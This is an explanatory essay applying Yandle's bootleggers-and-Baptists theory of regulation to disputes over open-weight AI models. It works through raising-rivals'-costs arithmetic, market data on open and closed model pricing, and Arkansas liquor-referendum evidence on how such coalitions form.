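# Bootleggers-and-Baptists coalitions and the regulation of open AI models

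## What is a bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition, and which AI rules are in dispute?

A bootleggers-and-Baptists coalition is a pairing, often unplanned, of supporters who want a government rule on moral or public-interest grounds and supporters who profit from it. The American economist Bruce Yandle named the pattern in 1983, and scholars have since applied it to antitrust law, tobacco and health insurance, among other subjects. Since 2023, critics of AI regulation have applied it to AI too. They claim that people who fear catastrophic harm from AI, and so ask for limits on models anyone can download, help the companies that sell access to models they do not release.

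In this model, supporters with moral motives are called Baptists and those who profit are called bootleggers. Mitch Kokai explains in Carolina Journal's *Bootleggers Baptists Cause Economic Losses* that today's Baptists need no religious motive and bootleggers need not break any law.

### Sunday closing, and regulators who knew economics

The original example is the Sunday closing law for bars and liquor stores. Baptists lobby for it because they think drinking does harm. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, like it because it closes their legal competitors every Sunday. Yandle, who introduced the phrase in the 1983 magazine article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, adds that the regulators are content too, since a law that closes everybody is easy to administer.

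The bootleggers-and-Baptists story is thin as history. In a tribute printed in Boudreaux and Meiners's *The Legacy of Bruce Yandle*, Richard McKenzie, who taught with Yandle at Clemson University, recalls that the story came from talk Yandle had heard growing up in Georgia, and that Yandle's article mentions it only in passing. The story illustrates the idea, but evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

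Yandle came to the idea through his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body he joined in 1976, where he reviewed rules that other agencies proposed on pollution, transport, trade and health. He arrived with a list of regulations he thought were absurdly expensive. One required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every stack, although a target for the whole plant would have removed as much pollution for much less money. He blamed ignorance, and thought the country would save billions if economists taught regulators a little supply and demand. But when he talked to the regulators, he found that many of them already knew quite a bit of economics. He was more surprised to find that people from the regulated industries did not always oppose the costly rules, and that some were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of them.

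Yandle went back to his university confused and changed two assumptions. He had assumed that regulators try to keep costs to society low. Perhaps, like most people, they try to make things easier for themselves, by avoiding mistakes, enforcement work and the displeasure of legislators with factories in their districts. That would explain the stack-by-stack rule, because requiring the same percentage for every stack leaves few decisions to get wrong and is simple to check. He had also assumed that industry wants to be left alone. He now supposed that firms and workers want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully written rule can provide all of this while the public sees only a public purpose.

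Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle generalized the theory, arguing that durable social regulation evolves when two distinctly different groups both demand it. Social regulation means rules about health, safety, the environment or morals, rather than rules that set prices or allot routes. Baptists supply the public justification, while bootleggers stay in the background and spend part of the profit they expect from the rule on the political effort to get it.

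In the 1999 version, Yandle adds that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle, so they would back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking. Baptists care about the principle and monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required every new coal-fired power station to install scrubbers, costly devices that clean the exhaust, even if it burned cleaner coal. Most environmental groups were pleased. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States were also pleased, because the law removed much of the reason to buy cleaner coal from the West.

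The formula is about durable rules. Yandle's 1983 article treats a rule in force as the settlement of an expensive political fight, which holds until something outside disturbs it, such as a new technology. He says microwave and satellite links, for example, weakened the demand for AT&T's protected telephone monopoly. So the theory does not say that every rule needs both groups, or that having both guarantees success. Art Carden, reviewing the later book on the subject for the Independent Institute, points to an example of each exception. The book describes the American bank rescue of 2008 as the work of a bootlegger without a Baptist, though Carden doubts it. And in late nineteenth-century London, brewers who were losing drinkers and Methodists who were losing worshippers both opposed the Salvation Army, and failed.

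### No conspiracy required

A preacher who campaigns to ban Sunday alcohol sales may be sincere and may never have met a bootlegger. Economist Adam Smith, Yandle's grandson and co-author, said in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview* (2014) that the Baptists of the Prohibition era were "kind of oblivious" to how much they had helped illegal sellers. Similarly, Carden notes that Smith and Yandle do not claim in their book that the two groups work together, only that a policy emerges because both back it.

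A bootlegger can also be sincere, as when an executive believes in a rule that enriches the company. In their 2014 book *Bootleggers & Baptists*, Yandle and Smith define a Baptist by an "avowed" higher purpose and a bootlegger by the pursuit of economic gain, and one organisation can easily meet both definitions. This overlap complicates the model more for AI than for liquor, because some of the people who warn about AI also sell it.

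Smith also said in that interview that when no bootlegger is visible, one may still be hidden. This is sensible advice about where to look, but treating it as a rule of inference would make the model impossible to refute, because a dispute with no profiteer would count as one with a well-hidden profiteer.

### The older theory it belongs to

Yandle called his model a footnote to the work of two Chicago economists, George Stigler and Sam Peltzman. Before them, the more cynical students of regulation talked of "capture", the steering of a regulator towards the interests of the industry it oversees. Yandle objected that many groups try to capture a regulator, and the theory did not explain which would succeed. Stigler took up that question in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). His central thesis was that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit.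 The article is now so famous as a statement of capture that readers may not notice the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler argued that an industry with political power will usually prefer control over the entry of new rivals to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then take a share of it.

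Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing short-haul freight to them. States tended to allow heavier trucks if their farmers owned many trucks, their rail hauls were long (so trucks threatened the railways less) and their roads were good. Together, these factors account for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler used road quality as a proxy for the public's concern about highway damage, and it was clearly related to the four-wheel limits, so even in his own data organised interests do not explain everything.

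In Peltzman's version of the theory, no single interest gets its way entirely, because politicians have to balance the demands they face, and in doing so they serve at least part of the public interest. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports his later view that rules which on balance improve health or safety can still weaken competition. His example is the American requirement to prove new drugs safe and effective, because a large established company can afford to meet it far more easily than a small innovator. Yandle adds to Stigler and Peltzman an account of how public-interest arguments end up serving private interests. He argues that neither moral appeals nor campaign money can secure a rule alone.

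### Four forms of coalition

Smith thinks the two groups increasingly recognise each other. The 2014 book sorts their dealings into four forms, which Kokai lists and which Sloboda's review of *Bootleggers and Baptists* (2017) illustrates:

- **Covert.** The bootlegger talks like a Baptist: an industry asks for import restrictions in order, it says, to protect consumers from shoddy foreign goods.
- **Non-cooperative.** Both groups pursue the same end separately, as temperance societies and illegal sellers did with Sunday closing.
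- **Cooperative.** The bootlegger supports the Baptist directly: during the fight over the 2010 Affordable Care Act, Walmart gave a large donation to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, and signed a joint letter with it and a trade union.
- **Coordinated.** Government itself assembles the coalition, as the Obama White House did with insurers, drug companies, unions and patient groups for the same act.

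Kokai and Sloboda describe the non-cooperative form differently. The version above is Kokai's. In Sloboda's, one of the groups splits and a faction sides with the other group, for instance when firms with a new technology join campaigners against firms with an old one. The difference matters for AI because AI companies disagree about regulation, and some have sided with campaigners against other AI companies.

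In a coordinated coalition, the bootleggers may have less control than the name suggests. Smith (2015), in *How the Affordable Care Act Empowers HHS to Cartelize the Health Care Industry*, calls the government organiser a "televangelist" and describes how it bargained. Senator Max Baucus told drug companies that they would benefit from reform and would have to pay for that benefit. The head of the US Chamber of Commerce warned that any business that stayed out of the negotiations would lose out. Insurers got the law they wanted, which forced everyone to buy their product, but failed to block a provision that hurt them. A firm may join the negotiations to limit its losses, so its participation is weaker evidence of profit than it first appears.

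Nearly all of these examples come from people who disliked the laws. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the book, and Kokai opens with renewable-energy rules that he calls misguided. Cases chosen this way can establish that the pattern occurs, but they provide little evidence of how common it is or how many lasting rules have no bootlegger.

### Open-weight and closed models

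A trained AI model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing hardware can run the model. An open-weight model's developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and sell access over the internet. Most frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current models, earn their money by selling this access.

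In their 2026 law-review article *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to dividing the field in two like this. They count eight components of an AI system, including the computing hardware, the training data and the source code, and each can be more or less open. They have a point, since a model with public weights may well have secret training data. But they also observe that policy documents deal almost entirely with the weights, which makes practical sense because nobody can take weights back once they are public.

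The developer of a closed model runs the only copies, so it can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, or correct a fault for everyone at once. Once a developer releases a model's weights, copies sit on machines it does not know about. As Nobel and colleagues put it, the developer can no longer enforce safeguards on downstream users, patch the copies in circulation or prevent harmful uses. It can publish a safer version, but nobody has to install it, and the old one keeps working. Criminals built WormGPT, a tool for writing malware and convincing phishing emails, on an open model called GPT-J. The same loss of control makes open weights attractive to a hospital, which can run a diagnostic model on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company.

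How much this matters commercially depends on how good the open models are. The usual measure is the lag, the time an open model takes to match the best model available. The research organisation Epoch AI put it at around three months on average in October 2025, a figure that Nobel and colleagues cite, and at about four months in May 2026. A lag that short gives safety advocates and closed developers serious reasons to want the same limits. A dangerous capability that appears in a closed model will be available for download within the year, and it can't be recalled after that. The closed developer also has only a few months to charge for a model before a rival gives away a near-equivalent.

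Companies' positions shift, though. Meta championed open models in 2024, but a year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that it would have to be careful about what it released. OpenAI moved the other way. Sam Altman conceded in January 2025 that the company might have been on the wrong side of history about openness, and in August it published an open model. The opponents of regulation can also include both commercial interests and people acting on principle. Nobel and colleagues note that technology giants can use openness to entrench their power. Chips are a complement of AI models, meaning that they sell better when models are cheap, so a chip maker has a commercial reason to defend free models alongside the researchers who defend them on principle.

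### The rules in dispute

Most of the quarrels concern one of these kinds of rule:

- **Licensing:** a developer must get a government permit before it trains or releases certain models.
- **Mandatory testing before release:** a developer must check a model for dangerous abilities, or let someone else check it, before the public can use it.
- **Liability for modified copies:** the original developer answers in court for harm done with a version that somebody else has altered.
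- **Bans on foreign models:** a government forbids its agencies, or everyone, to use models from certain countries, China above all.
- **Action against distillation:** the law or the companies try to stop developers from training a model on the outputs of a competitor's model.
- **Chip export controls:** a government restricts the sale of advanced AI chips abroad.
- **Compute thresholds:** a rule applies only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation.

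A rule on this list can shut out open-weight models without mentioning them. The standard example is SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to Nobel and colleagues, it would have required safety certifications tied to monitoring and post-release duties, which the developer of an open-weight frontier model cannot fulfil for the reasons above. They add that older open-source software never faced comparable requirements; governments restricted only narrow categories of code, such as strong encryption. Yandle's observation about details applies here, since a safety advocate may want a duty to monitor models because monitoring prevents harm, while a closed developer already monitors its own models and could comply at little cost.

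## When does a firm gain from a rule that also binds it?

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Salop and Scheffman set out the conditions for it in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), published the same year as Yandle's article. Hviid and Olczak's *Raising rivals' fixed costs* credits them with the first formal model of the idea.

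Salop and Scheffman, writing about antitrust law, compared raising competitors' costs with a price war. In a price war, a large firm loses money now in the hope of profit later, and it loses money faster than its competitors because it sells the most. Raising competitors' costs is profitable immediately, even if they stay in business, because they sell less and the large firm can then raise its price or take more of the market.

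One of Salop and Scheffman's examples is a wage agreement that covered the whole American coal mining industry. Every mine paid the higher wage, but the agreement hurt the small mines more because they used more labour than the large mechanised ones. Regulation can work the same way. Salop and Scheffman observe that a compulsory product standard may exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

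Yandle's 1999 retrospective for the Cato Institute describes a case from forestry. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed millions of acres of federal forest to logging. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company that owned forests, employed biologists to search for more owl habitat outside its own land.

### The arithmetic of a gain

Salop and Scheffman's model has one large firm and many small ones. The small firms take the market price as given, and the large firm sells to the customers they leave. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they supply less at any given price, so the large firm can charge more for the same output. It gains if that price rises by more than its own average cost. Separating the part of its extra cost that grows with sales from the part that is fixed gives:

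change in profit ≈ q(Δp − Δc) − F

Here q is the firm's output, Δp is the rise in the price customers will pay for it, Δc is the rise in the cost of each unit, and F is the fixed cost of compliance. The formula holds output at its old level, but the firm can usually do slightly better by adjusting output afterwards.

A hypothetical developer of closed models sells 50 trillion tokens a month at $5 per million, for revenue of $250m. (A token is a fragment of text, roughly a word or less.) A new rule restricting open-weight models raises the price this developer can charge by $0.20 per million tokens, but also adds $0.05 per million to its costs and requires $3m a month of fixed spending on compliance. The developer earns an extra $0.15 per million tokens, or $7.5m a month on 50 trillion tokens. After the fixed spending, it is $4.5m a month better off.

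Now suppose customers can switch to foreign open models that are not subject to the rule, which limits the price rise to $0.05. The extra revenue barely covers the extra unit cost, and the developer loses $3m a month. It would break even if the price rose by $0.11, about 2% of its price.

The size of Δp depends on how easily buyers can go elsewhere. In Salop and Scheffman's model:

Δp = m / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ)s))

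- **m** is the rise in the competitors' cost of supplying one more unit.
- **ε** is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%.
- **s** is the corresponding elasticity of the competitors' supply.
- **σ** is the large firm's market share.

If the rule costs competitors $0.30 per million tokens, and ε = 1, s = 4 and σ = 1/2, the price rises by $0.20, as in the example. Suppliers the rule doesn't cover have the same effect as a higher ε, because they give buyers an alternative. If ε is 10, the price rises by only $0.05.

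Leakage, the loss of customers to suppliers that a rule does not cover, largely determines which rules a firm should want. A closed developer interested only in profit has little reason to lobby for domestic limits on open weights while customers can still download similar foreign models. It should prefer measures that reach those models, such as a ban on using them, action against distillation, or limits on the chips used to train them. A domestic open-weight developer has even more reason to worry about leakage, since a domestic rule would burden it and spare its foreign competitors. It might well support a ban on foreign models while opposing any limit on its own models.

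A domestic release rule also can't change some of the things that make foreign models cheap. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi names two probable causes. One is distillation, which, if the claims about it are true, lets open developers benefit from work that closed developers paid for. The other is Chinese industrial policy, which Artzi calls only a likely cause because outsiders can't see how much support the Chinese companies receive.

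A fixed cost F of $3m a month is 1.2% of the invented developer's revenue, but it would take 60% of the revenue of a start-up with monthly sales of $5m. Because a fixed cost doesn't raise the cost of producing another token, it gives competitors that stay in business no direct reason to raise their prices. The large firm benefits from F when it drives competitors out or keeps them from entering.

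A rule can even raise profits when it burdens all firms equally. Salop and Scheffman show that this can happen in an industry that newcomers can't easily enter, if buyers are not very sensitive to price and the rule raises the cost of the last unit by more than the average cost. The established firms then all raise their prices by more than the rule costs them. So if a rule applies only to frontier developers, a group of closed developers could in principle gain from it without disadvantaging each other.

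A firm can gain from a rule without its customers losing. Salop and Scheffman allow that if a rule makes a product more attractive and so raises demand, buyers may be better off even at a higher price. A hospital, for example, might willingly pay more for a model that has passed a demanding safety test. The formula's Δp does not distinguish this kind of price rise from one caused by weaker competition.

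### How much money is at stake?

The profit a firm earns because a rule limits competition is called a rent. Nobody has measured the rent that closed developers would earn from limits on open weights, but price and usage data give some idea of its size.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, collected data from May to September 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one interface. Open models handled about 20% of the tokens and earned about 4% of the revenue. Their average price, weighted by usage, was $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models, and they scored about 90% as high on a test of graduate-level science questions. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, compared models of equal measured ability and found that open ones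 were about 90% cheaper but handled less than 30% of the tokens.

Open models are cheap largely because many companies sell access to the same one. Any host can download the weights for free, so its main cost is computing, and a host that charges much more than that cost will lose customers to another. Nagle and Yue found 16 hosts offering DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5. Five outlets sold Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the number of hosts grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, with most of them serving open models.

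This competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing, but they may stay above it. Nagle and Yue found only a weak correlation (−0.23) between the number of hosts offering an open model and the logarithm of its price. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) tested an experimental marketplace in which hosts bid for each customer's queries. The cheapest adequate host wins, but its price depends on the next cheapest host's costs, so it keeps the difference. The winner's margin ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required.

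Not all of the price gap is a rent, because closed developers already charge these prices with open models on the market. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open models disappeared and their users had to buy the cheapest closed model at least as good, total spending on the platform would rise by only 1.0% to 3.5%. Scaled up to a market they put at $35.1 billion for 2025, the increase would be $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, and part of it would go on the computing needed to serve the new customers.

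However, that estimate holds closed models' prices constant, so it omits the Δp that existing customers would pay. In the model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?*, this increase would come mainly from the middle of the market. Low-value users take the cheap open model, high-value users stay with the premium closed one, and the closed seller cuts its prices for the users in between to keep them. Without an open alternative, it could withdraw those discounts. The effect may be small at the top of the market. Demirer and colleagues found that new models in Anthropic's Sonnet series took customers mainly from older Sonnet models, with little effect on other companies' models.

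The estimate also leaves out revenue that closed developers might lose later. Nagle and Yue calculated that customers could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching to an open model whenever one was both cheaper and better on the tests. A closed developer that expects its customers to discover this has much more revenue to protect than it could gain from the present users of open models. Nagle and Yue's figure is probably too high, because they assumed that only price and test scores matter and extrapolated from a platform with around 1% of the market. In Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle accepts that switching can be expensive and that some worries about reliability, regulation and security are valid. Nagle is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, while three of the Demirer study's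 four authors work for Microsoft or Amazon.

By 2026 customers had started to move to open-weight models. Vercel, which runs a similar service, publishes a monthly index of its traffic. Its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts open-weight models at 36% of tokens in July, up from 11% in April. Their share of spending had stayed below 4% until June, then more than doubled to 8.6%. Nearly all of that growth came from two new models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, which were good enough to sell for more than eleven times DeepSeek's rate. The change in volume was greater on OpenRouter, where open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens in a 2026 snapshot of models identified as open or closed, according to Tunguz's post on an investor's blog, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*.

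Neither service is a fair sample of the market, because both attract customers who want to switch between models and neither records what people run on their own machines. Even so, Anthropic took 65% of the spending on Vercel's service in July with 30% of the tokens, and customers there can change models by editing one line of code. Many customers evidently think the best closed models are worth the money, so a limit on open weights would add less to Anthropic's prices than the gap in price suggests.

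Another reason to expect a small rent from a purely domestic rule is that limiting only what American developers may release would leave Chinese models available. Vercel's open-weight figures include models from four Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai.

### The firms that want cheap models

A price rise that benefits a model developer hurts its customers. An application company that buys 2 trillion tokens a month from the invented developer would pay $400,000 more each month after the $0.20 rise. Applications and chips are both complements of models, so companies that sell either stand to lose when models become more expensive.

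Each company in this chain would like strong competition at every stage except its own. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a company that sells model access to competing application firms. When those firms compete harder on price, their products get cheaper, people use them more, and demand for the model rises. But the application firms also earn less from each improvement in quality, so they invest less in improving their products and buy less model access for that purpose. If improvements are expensive for them anyway, the first effect is stronger and the model seller can raise its price. Otherwise the seller has to cut its price. A cheap complement therefore usually helps, but how much depends on the firms' costs.

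A chip maker's short-run gain from cheaper models may be modest. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut increases use by slightly more than 10% in the short run. That estimate is based on day-to-day price changes by individual hosts, so some of the extra use probably comes from customers switching hosts, which doesn't increase total chip sales. The longer-run gain could be much larger if low prices lead people to build products that nobody would have built at higher prices.

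Specialised hosts such as Together AI, Groq and Cerebras have a more direct interest, because they typically serve only open models. A limit on new releases would leave them selling older and older products. Knowing how the large cloud companies make money is not enough to predict confidently which side they would take. They host open models, but Amazon and Google also sell access to Anthropic's closed models and Microsoft to OpenAI's, and Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

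The newsletter Interconnects predicts that the companies around open models will earn more in total than the leading closed developers, with the money spread over a great many firms. That would put them at a political disadvantage, because a company that gets only a tiny share of the benefit from lobbying has little reason to pay for it. A chip maker with most of its market, by contrast, would keep enough of the benefit to justify the expense.

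Developers that give their weights away also expect something in return. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, to estimate model owners' incentives. They found that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, and that companies release models anyway because of longer-term considerations. A company that has invested in openness this way would lose money if a rule stopped it from releasing its next model.

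### Paying someone else to make the case

A firm that would earn rents from a rule can lobby for it openly or give money to people who want the rule for moral reasons. *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers* (Shogren, 1990) treats this choice as a problem of how best to spend a budget, and shows that the firm should give the advocates some money unless certain conditions hold.

Suppose a rule is worth $90m to a firm, which is twenty months of the $4.5m-a-month gain in the earlier example, and its opponents spend $10m lobbying against it. If the firm spends x million dollars on lobbying, assume it wins with probability x/(x + 10). Its expected profit in millions of dollars is then 90x/(x + 10) − x, which is highest when it spends $20m. At that level, it has a 67% chance of winning and an expected profit of $40m.

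Now suppose that each dollar given to advocates counts double, because legislators trust advocates more than the firm. The probability of winning becomes 2x/(2x + 10), and the best amount to spend falls to $16.2m. The firm wins 76% of the time and expects to come out $52.6m ahead. It gives the whole amount to the advocates instead of lobbying in its own name.

Measured by its lobbying budget, the firm's effort is $20m in the first case and zero in the second, although the firm is after the same rent in both and is more likely to get it in the second. Shogren calls this effect a moral smoke screen. Because of it, spending in pursuit of a rent is extremely difficult to tell from spending in the public interest, so existing estimates of rent-seeking may well be too low.

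The result of the invented contest depends on assuming that advocates' money counts double. If a dollar given to them were worth even slightly less than a dollar of direct lobbying, the firm would give them nothing. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, offer one reason to think it is worth more. The public may turn against an interest group caught shaping policy purely for private gain, and moral arguments reduce that risk. But a secret donation can also come to light and damage the advocates' credibility. The contest also fixes the opponents' spending at $10m, though real opponents could spend more or support advocates of their own.

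Carden's review for the Independent Institute mentions both generous donations to existing groups and artificial grassroots groups that companies set up. These are quite different as evidence, because a group that a company created would not exist without the company's interest, while a donation to an existing group may only help it argue more loudly for what it already believed. Shogren's mechanism works in both cases. A chip maker that supports campaigners for open models can use it as much as a closed developer that supports campaigners for safety.

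### Rules that reward openness

The rules discussed so far make openness expensive, but others reduce its cost. The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from certain disclosure and documentation duties if the developer does not make money from the models. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study this kind of rule as a game between two firms. A "generalist" has built a general-purpose model, and a "specialist" can adapt it to a particular use.

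The regulator first announces a threshold θ, the degree of openness at which a model counts as open, and a penalty p, the regulatory cost for a model that falls short. The firms then bargain over how to divide their revenue. After that, the generalist chooses how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

Openness moves costs and revenue from one firm to the other. A generalist that opens its model can no longer charge for its use and has to pay for documenting and releasing it. In return it gains some reputation, and its users pay to run the model. The specialist can improve an open model more cheaply but has to host it. Comparing the generalist's profit from staying closed with its profit from just meeting the threshold, Qiu and colleagues find that it opens the model only if:

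p > θ(δα₁ + α₀ − εα₁ − cα₁)

In this formula, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, δ is the generalist's share of the revenue, ε is the reward in reputation, and c is the cost of running the model. This ε is unrelated to the elasticity above. The penalty must exceed the revenue given up plus the cost of release, minus the reputation gained and the running costs saved. The more openness the regulator demands, the larger the penalty has to be.

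If the penalty is too small for the threshold, the generalist keeps its model closed and pays the penalty. Both firms lose, and the model is no more open than before. If the threshold and penalty are both very high, the generalist may withdraw the model. The effects of a better-chosen rule depend mainly on the model's initial quality. With a weak model, both firms can gain because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. With a strong model, the rule transfers money from the generalist to the specialist because the generalist gives up sales it could have made without help. Qiu and colleagues compare this to Meta, which gave up licensing revenue from its Llama models while others built improved versions of them.

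A company's interest in openness can therefore change as its models get better. In the unregulated version of the game, the generalist generally prefers to keep its model closed once the model performs well enough to sell by itself. A company with a weaker model may favour openness, and a rule that rewards it, until it catches up.

Companies that agree open models deserve an exemption could still fight over the definition of "open," because they have a commercial interest in who qualifies. A low threshold exempts a developer that publishes its weights but keeps its training data secret, while a high one exempts only developers that publish nearly everything.

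The game has only one generalist, so it can't show one model developer using a rule against another. Qiu and colleagues leave that for later work. They also assume that more openness and better performance are generally good, but acknowledge that a real regulator would have to consider safety risks too.

### Which firms each rule should help

The same reasoning gives a rough prediction for each kind of disputed rule, but the predictions for distillation and chips depend on technical facts that may change. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, distillation is becoming harder because more of the value now lies in training environments and prompts that a developer can hide. If that continues, a ban on distillation would be worth less to closed developers. The same article reports that the Chinese companies leading in open models constantly complain about a shortage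 of computing power, which suggests that chip controls raise their costs.

The table covers only profit under a domestic rule that the government enforces. The last column lists the circumstances in which the gains would shrink or disappear.

| Rule | Firms it should help | Firms it should hurt | What would reduce the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Established closed developers, which can spread the cost over large sales | Start-ups, domestic open-weight developers and the hosts that serve their models | Foreign open models that remain available |
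| Mandatory testing before release | Closed developers that already test, and companies that sell testing | Small developers, and open-weight developers if duties continue after release | Cheap tests, or an exemption for small firms |
| Liability for modified copies | Closed developers, which control every copy | Open-weight developers, and application firms that rely on adapting their models | Foreign developers that domestic courts can't reach |
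| Bans on foreign models | Domestic developers, both closed and open-weight | Foreign developers, and the hosts and application firms that use their models | A ban that covers only government agencies, or strong domestic open models |
| Action against distillation | Closed developers whose models others copy | Developers that train on those outputs, and customers who buy the cheaper results | Weak enforcement abroad, or distillation becoming less useful |
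| Chip export controls | Domestic developers with foreign competitors, and domestic buyers when chips are scarce | Chip makers and foreign developers | Smuggling, foreign-made chips, or training methods that need less computing |
| Compute thresholds | Developers whose models fall below the threshold | Frontier developers, especially open-weight ones if duties continue after release | Light duties, or a threshold so high that it covers almost nobody |

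## What does the model predict, and how has it done when tested?

Evidence that a firm would gain from a rule is fairly easy to find, but it doesn't show that the firm helped bring the rule about. To explain rules, the model has to make predictions that could turn out wrong. Yandle's writings contain at least five such predictions, and economists have tested some of them, mostly on alcohol sales laws.

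### Five predictions

The central prediction is that a campaign with both kinds of supporter wins more often than advocates alone.

The model also predicts that a firm will care more about a rule's wording than its purpose. Yandle applies this to pollution control. A factory that already uses a particular filter, or owns its patent, should support a rule that requires that filter. It has much less reason to support a cap on emissions, because a competitor might find a cheaper way to stay under it.

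If firms influence a rule's wording, the model predicts that the rule will be more lenient toward existing producers than newcomers. Yandle's signs of such influence include prescribed technologies, exemptions for existing plants and stricter limits for new ones, as in the scrubber rule of 1977. The nearest equivalents for AI would be an exemption for models already on the market, or a required safeguard that works only while the developer controls every copy.

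The model predicts that advocates will then help police the rule. Yandle points out that environmental groups find it easier to sue over a technical breach of a statute than to prove in court that pollution did damage.

Finally, the model predicts that the rule will outlast the reasons for it. In 1983 Yandle named four kinds of change that could end support for a rule: a new technology, a population shift, an unexpected change in costs, or new information showing voters that the rule hurts them. He thought higher fuel prices and population shifts had helped bring about the deregulation of American trucking and airlines. Without such a change, even firms that dislike regulation may defend a rule that suits them. In *Bootleggers & Baptists: The Experience of Another Regulatory Economist* (2018), Susan Dudley, who once ran the federal office that reviews new regulations, observes that companies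 generally favour less regulation but coalitions often resist particular deregulatory measures. This prediction is the loosest of Yandle's, because after any repeal somebody can probably find a technology or a cost that had changed.

### Liquor stores and churches in Arkansas

The most detailed test is almost a literal version of the original story. Arkansas lets each county decide by referendum whether to allow alcohol sales. Liquor stores just outside a dry county would lose some of their trade with its residents if the county legalised sales. Many churches in the county oppose legalisation on moral grounds. Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas’ Alcohol Fight*, counted at least 21 countywide attempts to legalise sales since 1993, when the state raised the signature requirement for a referendum to 38% of registered voters.

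Because of this high threshold, the outcome was decided at the petition stage rather than at the vote. Turnout is rarely above 50%, so a petition that qualifies has signatures equal to at least about three-quarters of the votes cast. Only ten of the 21 attempts reached the ballot, and all ten passed. To win, opponents therefore had to stop the petition, usually by paying lawyers to challenge signatures in court.

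Arkansas also makes campaign money unusually easy to trace. The Arkansas Code's *Financial reports* (2016) requires any committee that raises or spends more than $500 on a local alcohol question to report to the state's Ethics Commission. Horpedahl's paper, *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, uses these reports to show who paid for each campaign. It relies on news reports and newsletters for the churches' unpaid help.

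Sharp County had two attempts only four years apart. Horpedahl describes them in an article for the Cato Institute:

| | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Money from churches | About $17,000 | About $11,000 |
| Money from liquor stores and distributors | Just over $56,000 | None |
| Main spending | 94.5% on legal fees | Over three-quarters on advertising, nothing on legal fees |
| Result | Measure kept off the ballot | Alcohol sales legalised |

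In 2008 the churches and the liquor sellers formed separate committees and filed separate lawsuits. The courts merged the suits, which annoyed the churches' side. One of its members told a newspaper that taking money from alcohol interests had always been "out of the question". The case went to the Arkansas Supreme Court, and the petition no longer had enough signatures after the courts rejected some of them. No liquor committee appeared in 2012, and Horpedahl could not establish why.

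The pattern was similar in the rest of the state. Eight petitions failed in seven other counties in 2014 and 2016, and almost all of those counties had an identifiable group of liquor interests opposing legalisation. Liquor stores spent $119,900 in Craighead County and $280,000 in Faulkner County, and their side raised more than $300,000 in Johnson County.

By contrast, only one of the 11 counties that legalised sales from 2006 to 2020 did so against a large liquor-store campaign. That was Saline County in 2014, where the stores' side raised $157,500 and supporters of legalisation raised over $700,000, most of it from Walmart, which also had a profit motive.

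Churches and stores seldom cooperated openly. In Jacksonville, however, a pastor who had failed to raise money from local churches turned to nearby liquor stores and said so publicly. More often, churches and stores played different roles. In Craighead County, liquor stores in neighbouring counties supplied all the money for two opposition committees, Local Citizens for Safety and Prosperity and Craighead Pride. The local television station interviewed the head of a religious organisation and didn't mention the stores' donations. In Newton County, a pastor announced that his church would display the names of everyone who signed the petition. He said this would let people check for forgeries, but Horpedahl suspects it may also have discouraged people from signing.

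### What the Arkansas cases can show

Horpedahl concludes that the evidence strongly supports Yandle's model. In Arkansas, churches that fought the petitions without liquor money nearly always lost. The study covers failed petitions as well as successful ones, which is an advantage over most work on these coalitions, which usually starts from a law and looks for somebody who profited.

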